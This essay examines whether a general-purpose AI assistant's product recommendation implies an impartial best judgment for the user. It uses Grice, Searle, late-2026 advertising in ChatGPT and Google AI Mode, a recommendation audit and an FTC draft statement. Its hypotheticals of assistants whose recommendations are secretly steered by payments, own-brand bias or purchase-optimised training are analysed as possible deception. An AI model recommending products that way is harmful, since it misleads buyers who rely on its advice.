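# Whether an AI assistant's recommendation implies impartiality, and how the assistant's role changes the answer

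## What a recommendation says, what it implies, and who is speaking

People often ask general-purpose AI assistants, which aren't tied to a single shop or brand, what to buy. Suppose a user describes a budget and a noisy train commute, asks which headphones to get, and the assistant replies, "I'd get the X." The reply doesn't state that the X is the best choice for this user or that its maker paid nothing for the recommendation, but the user may well believe both. On one view, they would be right to, because an assistant's recommendation implies its best judgment of what suits the user. On a second view, a recommendation doesn't imply this, and on a third, it depends on who is speaking. The disagreement matters because AI companies now sell advertising in their assistants, and a recommendation can mislead a buyer by implying something false, even if everything it states is true.

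Other speakers use the same sentence. When a friend who owns several pairs of headphones says "I'd get the X", the listener knows the friend gains nothing from the sale. A clerk in an electronics store, who may be on commission, says it only about the pairs the store stocks. A branded shopping bot, a chatbot that a shop, brand or booking site runs to help customers buy what it sells, displays it on the store's own website. The general-purpose assistant displays it in the same window where the user asks about unrelated things, such as a rash or a cover letter. These speakers differ in *role*, the part that listeners understand a speaker to play in an exchange, such as adviser or seller. The role determines whose interests listeners expect the speaker to serve.

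### From the words to the message

In 1975 the philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term *implicature* for something a speaker conveys without stating it, and his account of how this works is the standard one. Grice held that listeners assume a speaker is following a *cooperative principle*, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires, when it is needed. He spelled out this principle in four groups of maxims.

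- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In Grice's petrol-station example a driver tells a passer-by "I'm out of petrol" and hears "There's a petrol station round the corner". The passer-by has not said that the station is open. The driver gets there by reasoning roughly as follows:

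1. The passer-by has mentioned a petrol station, and I have no reason to think they aren't trying to help.
2. If they believed the station was closed, mentioning it would be irrelevant to my problem.
3. So they must think it is open, or at least have no reason to think it closed.
4. They know I can work this out and have done nothing to stop me, so they mean me to believe it.

The last step separates an implicature from a conclusion that the listener merely reaches. The driver might also infer from the passer-by's accent that they grew up nearby, but even if that is true, the passer-by did not communicate it. Similarly, a user might believe that an assistant is impartial because its tone is flat, or because it was right about the rash. If that belief is false, the user is mistaken about the assistant, but "I'd get the X" did not imply that the assistant was impartial. Evidence that people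 trust assistants is therefore not, by itself, evidence of what a recommendation implies.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature, unlike a logical consequence. The cancellation can be explicit, as when the passer-by adds "but it's closed today", which involves no self-contradiction. The context can also cancel an implicature by keeping it from arising. If two surveyors are listing the buildings in a district and one mentions a petrol station round the corner, the other won't conclude anything about its opening hours, because the purpose of their conversation doesn't call for it. A speaker can also opt out of cooperating altogether with a remark like "my lips are sealed".

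Rewording a recommendation usually doesn't change what it implies. Most implicatures come from the content of a remark and the purpose of the exchange, so "the X is the one to go for" implies whatever "I'd get the X" implies. Implicatures from the maxim of manner are the exception, since they depend on phrasing. A company that wanted its assistant's recommendations not to imply impartiality would therefore have to disclaim it explicitly or offer the assistant in a setting where users don't infer it.

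Taken literally, "I'd get the X" only reports what the speaker would do, which is a minor fact about a friend and hardly meaningful for a chatbot that doesn't buy or wear headphones. But the user asked what *they* should get, and the reply is relevant only if the speaker's choice is a guide to theirs. So the user concludes that the speaker rates the X as a good choice for someone with this budget and this commute. The user can also infer that the speaker has some evidence for that (the maxim of quality) and would have mentioned a clearly better pair if they knew of one (the maxim of quantity). Few people would object to these inferences, and the clerk's reply seems to imply about as much, though only about the store's stock.

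The dispute is over whether a recommendation also carries the *best-judgment implication*, the supposed message that the speaker judges this option best for the listener on the listener's interests alone. To infer this, the listener has to assume that both parties accept helping the listener choose well as the whole purpose of the exchange. That assumption is safe between friends. In a store, both parties know that the store is there to sell things, so a shopper who concluded that the clerk had given no weight to the store's profit would be relying on a premise the clerk never supplied. People have a settled understanding of what they are doing when they talk to a clerk. They have had only a few years to develop one for asking a general-purpose assistant about headphones, and the largest assistant has carried ads for less than a year.

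A seller's divided loyalty does not seem to prevent implicature, even though Grice's account rests on cooperation. Suppose two people are planning a holiday in France. One asks where their old acquaintance Gérard lives, and the other, who plainly knows the address, answers "somewhere in the South of France". The first person gathers that the second would rather not visit Gérard. The remark implied this even though the speaker was holding back and the listener could tell. Likewise, a clerk's known interest in the sale may change what "I'd get the X" implies without stopping it from implying anything.

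Grice's distinction between *generalized* and *particularized* implicatures affects who has the burden of proof. Generalized implicatures arise in almost any setting unless something blocks them. For example, "John ate some of the cookies" suggests that John left a few, whoever is speaking. Particularized implicatures need a specific context. If the best-judgment implication is generalized, the clerk's words carry it by default, and anyone who denies that must explain what blocks it. If it is particularized, anyone who finds it in the assistant's words must point to something in the assistant's situation that creates it. The linguist Robyn Carston doubts that the two kinds are separate and sees a continuum from implicatures that arise very often to ones that depend on a situation unlikely to recur. If she is right, the burden is also a matter of degree.

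### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Whether a recommendation that implies something false wrongs the user depends partly on what we call it, and the everyday words are imprecise. *Lying* is usually defined as stating something you believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. A clerk who says "we're out of the Y", knowing there is a stack of them in the back room, is lying.

*Misleading* is causing a false belief without stating a falsehood. It can be accidental. A clerk might truthfully praise the X's battery life and leave the commuter thinking that the X also blocks noise well. *Paltering* is deliberately misleading someone with true statements. If the commuter asks whether the X will keep out the sound of a train, a paltering clerk truthfully replies that it has the newest noise-cancelling chip on the market, but doesn't mention that the older chip works better.

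*Withholding* is leaving out something the listener would want to know, such as the clerk's commission. A listener who has no belief about commissions and forms none is uninformed but not misled. Listeners can, however, draw conclusions from silence. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy student that praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because a cooperative referee with something better to say would have said it. Similarly, a user who expects an assistant to mention any payment will take its silence to mean there was none, so withholding the fact of a payment misleads them. How many users have that expectation is an empirical question.

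In the traditional philosophical definition, to *deceive* someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deception is therefore broader than lying in that it doesn't require a false statement, but narrower in that it has to succeed. Successful paltering counts as deception, and a lie that nobody believes does not. Because the definition also requires intention, an honest mistake is never deception, even if it harms the listener. Some philosophers reject this last condition and allow for inadvertent deception. Biologists also need a definition without it to say that a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deceive birds. Under American consumer-protection law, a regulator can show that a seller's practice is deceptive without proving that the seller meant it to be.

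When a chatbot makes the recommendation, the intention condition raises the question of whose intention counts. Whether language models have intentions is disputed, but many cases don't require an answer. If people at a company instruct their assistant to favour the X and keep quiet about it, expecting users to think the choice impartial, those people have the intention and the assistant is their instrument. The question is harder when nobody gave such an instruction. A company might train its assistant partly on whether users complete a purchase, and the assistant's recommendations might drift toward products from partner shops that have an easy checkout. Users who took those recommendations to be impartial would then believe something false, though nobody planned it. On the traditional definition, this may be misleading but is not deception, at least until somebody at the company notices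 the drift, sees what users believe, and decides to change nothing.

### What "impartial" could mean

Someone who learns that money was involved in a recommendation might protest that it "wasn't impartial". They might be objecting to the outcome (the X is not the best pair for them), the process (the assistant did not choose based on their interests alone) or just the money (somebody paid). Each of these can be true when another is false, as variations on the headphones example show.

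| What happened | Is the X best for the user? | Chosen on the user's interests alone? | Did nobody pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant compares reviews with the user's needs and correctly picks the X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It does the same with outdated reviews and misses the newer, better Y | No | Yes | Yes |
| The maker of the X buys extra weight in the ranking, and the X would have come first anyway | Yes | No | No |
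| The assistant's own company makes the X and tilts the ranking toward it | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Every shop pays the same commission on every pair, and the ranking ignores it | Perhaps | Yes | No |

The best-judgment implication is about how a recommendation is chosen, and *impartial* also refers to this process in this debate. A recommendation is impartial when it is chosen without giving weight to anyone's gain but the user's. An impartial recommendation can still be wrong, as in the second row.

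In the third row, the user gets the right headphones at a fair price, so a defender of paid recommendations can fairly ask where the harm is. But the user got the right answer partly by luck. If the Y had been slightly better for them, the extra weight might still have put the X first, and they would have read the same reply. They have lost a reason to rely on the recommendation *before* finding out whether it was correct, which is when a buyer needs one. So the reply implied something true if "I'd get the X" implies only that the X is best, but something false if it carries the best-judgment implication.

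A rule about advertising will tend to be a rule about payment, because payment is easy to define and to put on a label. In the last two rows, such a rule would cover the harmless flat commission but not the company that favours its own headphones.

### Ads in assistants in late 2026

A *sponsored recommendation* is one whose content, order or emphasis was influenced by payment. Most ads that assistants currently carry appear near the answer and, at least officially, do not influence it.

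ChatGPT is the largest case. OpenAI began showing ads there to users in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, in a product with more than 1.2 billion weekly users, by the figures in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The number of advertisers had stood at 20,000 as recently as late August, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported. (The same briefing gives 83 countries rather than 89, but its own count of 63 in September plus 26 new ones comes to 89.)

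ChatGPT shows ads one at a time below the response, labelled and visually separated from it. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that ads do not influence answers and that showing an ad does not mean OpenAI endorses the product. By default, the model cannot see the ad under its reply, so a user might read "I'd get the X" above a sponsored card for the Y. Some ads let the user message the advertiser, which is close to a *sponsored agent*, a labelled chatbot that speaks for an advertiser inside the assistant.

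OpenAI's system picks the ad by its relevance to the conversation and by what advertisers bid. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use past chats and saved memories. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the mechanism as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid. Advertisers can pay for each click or each time the ad appears.

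How often ChatGPT users see an ad depends heavily on what they ask. In June, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. In August, the search-marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25 to 30% of commercial queries, about the same rate as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). Evertune, the marketing company that published Robinson's figures, reported the highest rate about four months after OpenAI opened its self-serve ad platform in May. Its *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* found ads on 72% of prompts with phrases like "where to buy", "best deals" or "under $300", and less often on questions about product quality, such as which car is most comfortable.

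These firms sell services to marketers and each used its own prompts, so their figures don't show a clear trend, though ads have probably become more common. Games was Robinson's lowest category in June, at 6.7%, and by September Southern (2026) reported a rate of 47% for video gaming in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*. For the headphones buyer, the pattern means that "where can I get the X under $300?" will probably bring up an ad, while "which pair is best on a train?", which asks for a judgment, is less likely to.

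ChatGPT's ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI does not show them to users it identifies as under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for lower usage limits.

Within the eligible group, exposure to ads seems to vary with income. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, ran more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports their main result as an odds ratio of 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income. This effect compounds, so when income is $50,000 higher, the odds of getting an ad are a little over a third as high. The researchers could not say why. They found no significant difference by race,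 but warned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

They also found the ads clearly separate from the text of the answers, which is some outside support for OpenAI's description of the layout. The SE Ranking data provide similar support. Search Engine Land reported that only 3.63% of the advertisers were also cited, and took this as a sign of how separate ChatGPT's ads and answers are. Neither finding rules out a subtler influence on what the assistant recommends, though neither suggests one.

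ChatGPT's rivals range from assistants with no ads to assistants whose ads are hard to pick out. Anthropic has said that its assistant Claude will stay free of ads, including sponsored links beside its answers and unsolicited product placements within them. According to *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026), Google is preparing ads for its Gemini app. The evidence is a job posting for an engineering director who would build advertising into the app and detect commercial intent over several turns of a conversation. When reporters asked about the posting, Google changed the job title but not the duties.

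AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, already has ads. Google places sponsored product listings alongside the AI-generated recommendations and says it marks them clearly. In October it extended these listings to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Two of Google's experiments integrate ads more closely with unpaid results. In September, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, described ads that looked like ordinary AI Mode responses, including the text links, with the word "Sponsored" above them. In October, Google appeared to test mixing paid products with unpaid ones under a line that could read either "Sponsored" or "All products". Schwartz, who writes about Google's search pages for a living, could not tell from the screenshots whether the items under "All products"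 were ads (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, 2026).

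## The view that an assistant's recommendation implies its best judgment for the user

A headphones buyer who reads "I'd get the X" may take it to mean that the assistant judged the X best for someone with their budget and commute, and gave no weight to anyone else's gain. If a recommendation implies the assistant's best judgment for the user, this buyer has understood the reply correctly. There are two ways to argue that it does. One uses Grice's maxims to derive the message as an implicature. The other, from the philosopher John Searle, treats the message as part of what giving advice is. The choice between them affects whether a company can disclaim the message.

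### Deriving the implication from the user's question

On Grice's account, the buyer could reason as follows:

1. I asked because I want to choose well, and I described my budget and commute so that the answer would fit them.
2. The assistant answered my question and has shown no other purpose, so I can presume that it shares mine.
3. What it "would get" is relevant to my question only as a guide to what I should get.
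4. If it thought the Y would serve me better, naming only the X would leave out the thing I most needed to know.
5. So it must think that nothing else available would serve me better than the X.
6. A payment from the X's maker would tell it nothing about what suits me. If the payment had affected its choice, it would have been serving a purpose besides mine, and I have presumed that it wasn't.
7. So it chose the X on my interests alone. The company that runs the assistant knows I can work this out and has done nothing to stop me.

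Step 4 depends on the kind of question the buyer asked. Grice's driver can use any open petrol station, so a passer-by who mentions one doesn't imply that it has the cheapest petrol in town. Linguists call this a "mention-some" question, because one suitable answer settles it. But a buyer who asks "Which headphones should I get?" will buy one pair and wants the right one. If they had asked for "a decent pair under $100", the reply would imply only that the X is decent and costs less than $100.

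The implied message also concerns only what the assistant thinks. No assistant has compared every pair of headphones on sale, so a sensible buyer will take the reply as a judgment based on the evidence the assistant had.

The conclusion in step 5 is weak because it allows payment to decide a tie. Suppose the assistant rates the X and the Y equal for this commuter and names the X because its maker pays. It's still true that nothing else would serve the buyer better. Close calls are probably common among headphones at the same price, so a company could sell a good deal of influence without its assistant ever recommending something it rated as inferior. To call such a recommendation misleading, one must also accept step 6, which works only if the buyer may presume that the assistant has no purpose but the buyer's.

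The best support for presuming that a recommendation reflects the assistant's best judgment for the user is the other help the assistant gives. Someone shopping for headphones may have had its help with a cover letter an hour earlier, in the same window, with no reason to think it was working for anyone else. Nothing on the screen changes when the conversation turns to headphones. The assistant has no stock to sell, and no shop's name appears at the top of the page. The buyer chose the topic and criteria, and the reply addressed them. If the assistant did start serving a second purpose at that point, only the company knew, and the buyer could interpret the recommendation only from what both sides knew.

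### Testing it by cancellation

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, so one test is to have the assistant add a denial. Compare three replies:

- "I'd get the X, though the Y would suit you better."
- "I recommend the X for you, though the Y would suit you better."
- "I'd get the X, though its maker pays us if you buy it."

A friend can sensibly say "I'd get the X, though the Y would suit you better." The friend may have a quieter commute or like more bass. The second clause cancels the implication that the X is best for the listener, but "I'd get the X" still reports the friend's own preference. An assistant doesn't commute or have a taste in bass, so if it added the same clause, "I'd get the X" would tell the user almost nothing. This suggests that nearly all the user learned from the original recommendation was the implied message that the X was best for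 them.

A speaker who says "I recommend the X for you" can't appeal to personal taste, and the addition comes close to self-contradiction. It resembles G. E. Moore's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe it". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. Speakers can usually deny an implicature without this kind of conflict.

The reply about payment is coherent and is still a recommendation, though the buyer will probably trust it less. So a speaker can give up the claim to impartiality and still recommend something. The word "though" also hints at what the buyer assumes. "I'd get the X, though the box is blue" sounds odd unless someone had a reason to expect another colour. "I'd get the X, though its maker pays us" needs no special background, presumably because the buyer would otherwise have assumed there was no payment.

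This is some evidence for the best-judgment implication, but not proof, because "though" can correct any expectation the buyer has, including one they brought to the conversation.

### Searle on advising

Searle's work helps explain why denying that the X suits the buyer spoils the recommendation. In *Speech Acts* (1969) he set out conditions for various things that people do with words, such as promising, requesting and warning. His conditions for advising someone to do something are roughly these:

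- The speaker has some reason to believe that the act will benefit the hearer.
- It isn't obvious to both of them that the hearer would do it anyway.
- The speaker believes that the act will benefit the hearer.
- The remark counts as an undertaking that the act is in the hearer's best interest.

Searle called the undertaking the *essential* condition because it makes the remark advice. He denied that advice is a kind of request, which counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do something. He thought advice was closer to telling people what is best for them. Insincere advice is still advice on this account, just as a promise to repay a loan is still a promise when the speaker never intends to repay it. Someone who advises a commuter to buy headphones while believing the headphones are useless has vouched for something they think is false.

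The biggest difference from Grice's account is that a disclaimer can cancel an implicature and leave the rest of the reply intact, but it can't do the same to a condition of advising. Suppose a company posts a notice that its assistant's recommendations "may not be in your interest". If users take the notice seriously, they will stop treating the replies as advice, and the assistant will be doing something else, such as advertising. If the replies still work as advice, the undertaking stands despite the notice.

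On Searle's account, the message also depends less on what a particular user was thinking. A listener has to be able to work out an implicature, but a promise binds the person who makes it even if the other party never thinks about what promising involves. An undertaking that comes with advice would work the same way. Surveys could still help to show whether users treat an assistant's replies as advice, but if they do, the undertaking follows without further evidence about what they expect.

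However, Searle's conditions don't fully establish that a recommendation implies the speaker's best judgment for the hearer. They concern the hearer's benefit and the speaker's belief in it, not the speaker's motives. A well-paid adviser who sincerely thinks the X is best for the commuter can meet all four. "Best interest" is also loose. Searle requires the speaker to believe only that the act will *benefit* the hearer, and any decent pair of headphones benefits a commuter who has none.

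It's also debatable whether "I'd get the X" is advice in Searle's sense. He suggested comparing "advise" with "recommend", "urge" and "advocate", but didn't give separate conditions for them. A publisher can recommend its new novel to the public without committing itself to the claim that buying it is in any particular reader's interest. The natural reply is that the buyer asked what *they* should get, and an answer to that question is advice whatever verb it contains.

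The two accounts probably work best together. Searle's explains why an assistant can't advise someone to buy the X while denying that it suits them. Grice's explains why the buyer may also conclude that no payment influenced the choice, unless the company tells them otherwise. If this is right, a company can disclaim impartiality and still have its assistant give advice, but it can't deny that the advice is meant to suit the user.

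### What companies tell users about their assistants

The Gricean derivation relied on the presumption that the assistant shares the buyer's purpose. AI companies encourage this presumption by calling their products assistants, since a personal assistant works for the person they assist. The word alone is weak evidence, because in Britain a *shop assistant* helps customers but works for the store. But a general-purpose assistant doesn't work for a store, so the obvious assumption is that it works for the user.

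OpenAI has gone further and stated most of the message explicitly. In its February announcement of the ads test, it wrote, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It added that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you", and listed their being "independent and unbiased" among the things that "will always remain true". If the product matches the sample screen in the announcement, users will also see a note to the same effect alongside the ad.

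OpenAI says on its help page that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. A buyer can share an ad for the Y with ChatGPT and ask whether the Y is any good, and OpenAI says that even then the advertiser has no influence over the reply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader promise in a January post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

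A user who has read these promises doesn't need an implicature to believe that "I'd get the X" is impartial, because the company has said so. If OpenAI then let a payment affect the recommendation, its statement would be false, and the dispute over what recommendations imply would hardly matter. For users who haven't read them, the promises bear on the last step of the derivation. A company that stays quiet might claim not to know what users conclude from a recommendation, but OpenAI can't easily do so, because it has told the public to conclude that its recommendations are impartial.

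The labels on ads may have a similar effect. When the card under a reply is labeled "Sponsored" and the reply isn't, a user will naturally take the reply to be unsponsored. This is an inference from the maxim of quantity, since a company that labels what advertisers paid for would have labeled the reply too if they had paid for it. Ads next to an answer could therefore make the answer seem *more* impartial, if the user notices the label.

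The promises have gaps, though. Most concern ads and advertisers, while Altman's covers any money OpenAI accepts to influence an answer. None of these clearly rules out an assistant that favours its own company's products, since nobody would be paying. Only the broader phrases, "most helpful to you" and "independent and unbiased", do that. They are also one company's promises, so a Gemini user can't rely on them.

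OpenAI's promise could also count against this view, since users who already took impartiality for granted wouldn't have needed it. Friends don't begin their recommendations by promising that nobody paid them, because nobody suspects it. But OpenAI made the promise while introducing ads, which gave users a new reason to wonder, so it may have been protecting an expectation they already had.

### Recommendations in the first person

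When an assistant says "I'd get the X", it presents the choice as its own. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured how often assistants do this. The team, led from Maastricht University, selected 117 questions about physical products that people had typed into chatbots. In September 2026 they submitted each question three times to ChatGPT, to Gemini and to Google Search, which often shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. They also sent the questions through the interfaces that OpenAI and Google provide for developers.

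This produced 1,536 responses. To study wording, the researchers used only the 836 from the versions ordinary consumers see. Of these, 700 named at least one product or brand, and the table gives the results for those 700.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls some product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Groups products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
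| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Average overlap between the products recommended on two tries | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The researchers used a language model to label the responses, after checking its labels against their own on a sample. They collected everything through Dutch internet addresses without logging in to ChatGPT or Gemini, so the figures may not hold for logged-in users in other countries. They could also recover AI Overviews from only 134 of 351 searches. However, these limitations can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 79% and 7%.

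The first-person wording matters because it changes whose judgment the user is hearing. When asked which phone has the best camera, in one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT answered "my pick right now is" and named an iPhone, while the AI Overview described an Oppo phone as "widely rated as the best overall camera phone". The AI Overview's wording attributes the judgment to reviewers, so it implies mainly that reviewers like the Oppo. ChatGPT's pick can only be the judgment of ChatGPT or the company behind it. An answer that lists five phones without choosing one implies even less, perhaps only that each is worth a look. The derivation therefore fits ChatGPT's typical answer much better than Google's.

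The clarifying questions complicate this a little, because an assistant that names a phone and then asks about the user's budget shows that its pick is provisional. This was reasonable in the audit, where the typical question was eight words long and the assistants had no earlier conversation to draw on, so they could hardly have judged what was best for that particular person. But an adviser who shared the user's purpose would also ask about their needs, so the questions make the pick seem less final but also suggest more strongly that it serves the user.

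Repeating a question often changed the answer. If each response listed ten products, ChatGPT's 18% overlap would mean that two responses to the same question shared about three products, compared with about six for AI Overviews. Asking ChatGPT again, typically two or three hours later, changed the products about as much as switching to AI Overviews did. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. The figures also cover every product recommended, so they don't measure how often the top pick changed. ChatGPT's wording also varied, with a first-person preference appearing on some tries but not others for 21% of the questions.

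ChatGPT, the assistant that most often says "my pick", also has the least stable picks. This could mean that it has no best judgment to express. Its recommendations would still imply one, just as a friend who picks at random and says "I'd get the X" implies that they have thought about it. The implication would then often be false, for a reason unrelated to money. Some of the variation may be harmless, because an honest adviser could name any of several products that are about equally good.

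Variation between an assistant's replies also makes paid influence harder for a user to detect. If a product appears in one reply and not in the next, the user can't tell whether chance or a payment put it there. A user who wants to know whether a recommendation is impartial therefore has little evidence beyond the company's word.

### The FTC's claim about what AI companies represent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has proposed something close to the best-judgment implication as a basis for enforcement. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released on 1 July 2026, concerns companies that steer their systems' answers without telling users. The statement's central claim is that these companies have represented to the public, both outright and by implication, that their systems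 "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources (quoted in Sayyed, 2026, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*).

The FTC relies partly on marketing, citing slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed regards as too vague to promise anything. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) adds Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC also bases its argument on the products' purpose. In Inside Privacy's (2026) summary, people value AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information, so they reasonably expect the systems to try to do that well.

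In the draft, the FTC also notes that people consult assistants about their health, money and relationships, and that they accept the output without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. It shows that people rely on assistants, but it is weak evidence of what the companies implied, because people might rely on them for convenience or because the answers have usually been right.

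The FTC concludes from these premises that a company probably deceives its users if it steers answers away from the objectives they set or reasonably expect, unless it makes this clear to them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices and doesn't treat "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes produce, as violations in themselves.

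The FTC's argument has an advantage over the derivation from Grice's maxims because it doesn't require deciding whether a chatbot can mean or intend anything. The message comes from what a company tells the public about its product before any conversation begins. But the FTC's claim is weaker in one respect. The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this, so "best output possible" doesn't straightforwardly mean "chosen on the user's interests alone".

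The FTC's position on disclaimers is closer to Grice's than to Searle's, because it allows companies to change what users expect. However, Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reported that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further a product departs from what users would otherwise assume.

The draft was prompted by President Trump's order that the FTC address state laws requiring changes to AI output, not by concern about advertising. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) described the problem as companies distorting answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives". In one of its examples, a company trains its model to correct what its developers see as historical injustices in the facts. Another concerns a Colorado law that might lead companies to alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination. None of the examples involves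 a company that is paid to recommend products.

The reasoning would extend to that case fairly easily. Someone who asks which headphones to get has set an objective, and a hidden payment that changes the answer steers it away from that objective. The FTC also says that a company's motive makes no difference, "[w]hether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, quote that line to attack it, because they think the draft violates the First Amendment. But even they accept that an assistant's product advice may be deceptive if it rests on a hidden financial interest, and point out that the FTC has long taken this position on search engines that don't clearly disclose sponsored results.

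The draft has no legal force of its own. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish it, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would be a policy statement, not a rule, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had made the implied claim and that the claim misled people.

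## The view that no such message is implied

A sceptic can accept that people trust AI assistants, often with good results, and still deny that "I'd get the X" implies an impartial choice. Four arguments support this denial. Two of them, if they succeeded, would completely refute the claim that a recommendation implies the assistant's best judgment. One is that users of a free service know who pays for it, and the other is that a language model can't mean anything by its output. The remaining two arguments, that an expectation is not a message and that many questions have no best answer, would refute only part of the claim.

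### An expectation is not a message

On this argument, buyers who rely on a recommendation take it for granted that nobody paid for it, but the recommendation doesn't imply this. Similarly, a tourist who asks a stranger for directions assumes that the stranger is sober, but "second left after the church" doesn't imply sobriety. If the stranger turns out to be drunk, he has implied nothing false, even though the tourist's assumption was wrong.

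The argument exposes a weak point in the Gricean derivation. Grice distinguished listeners' presumption that the speaker is cooperating from what they infer with its help. The headphones buyer presumes that the assistant shares their purpose and infers that it rates no other pair above the X. But the idea that it chose the X based only on the buyer's interests adds little to the initial presumption. The sceptic can say that the buyer assumed impartiality and mistook that assumption for something the assistant had conveyed.

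Lawyers have made a similar argument against the FTC's draft statement and its claim about the "best output possible". Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to early 2021, objects that the agency can't just assume that an ad implies a claim. It may infer the claim from the ad alone if the claim is reasonably clear from the ad. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as testimony, surveys or copy tests, in which researchers show people an ad and ask what they took it to mean. Sayyed thinks the FTC should have to do this separately for each company. Instead, it derived one promise for a whole industry from several companies' marketing.

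The American advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that those companies also advertise different things. xAI markets Grok as "unfiltered" and Anthropic markets Claude as "safe", and customers can choose between them on that basis. The groups found no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data behind the FTC's account of what people expect. Keith Fentonmiller complained in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the agency hadn't identified a single deceived consumer.

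Much of the marketing that the FTC quoted is also *puffery*, the legal term for boasts that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. The FTC (1983) said in its policy statement on deception, which it still applies, that it generally wouldn't pursue such boasts. Sayyed counts slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery because nobody could prove them false. Szóka and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which PragerU, a conservative media organisation, accused YouTube of betraying its public commitment to free expression. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were too vague to count as false advertising. In 2004, the FTC declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news itself.

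The FTC's figure for how rarely people check an assistant's answers shows that they rely on those answers, but not that they assume the answers are impartial. Sayyed points out that people could rely on them while expecting the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. Rail passengers similarly rely on a timetable without any belief about what the railway was trying to achieve with it.

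These objections weaken the FTC's argument more than they weaken the derivation from Grice, which relies on the buyer's question and the assistant's answer rather than on slogans. A company's public statements can still support that derivation, and OpenAI's promises are far more specific than "thinking partner". An investigator with access to OpenAI's systems could establish whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers, so the promise that they don't is not puffery. Even a boast can matter if it supports a more definite claim. The FTC once rejected the defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was harmless exaggeration, because in context the phrase supported the suggestion that the antenna was better than others.

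Proving an implied claim doesn't always require a survey, either. In the case that Sayyed cites for the rule, Kraft had advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removed some of the milk's calcium. The FTC decided from the ads themselves that they implied the slices kept all of it, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. In 1976, however, the FTC dismissed a complaint that a seller of unmarked souvenirs in Alaska had led buyers to think Alaska Natives made them by hand, because nobody had shown that buyers thought so.

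The buyer asked which headphones to get, so the recommendation's message that the X suits them is about as clear as Kraft's message about calcium. The message that no payment influenced the recommendation is more like the one about the souvenirs, because showing that it is implied requires evidence of what buyers expect.

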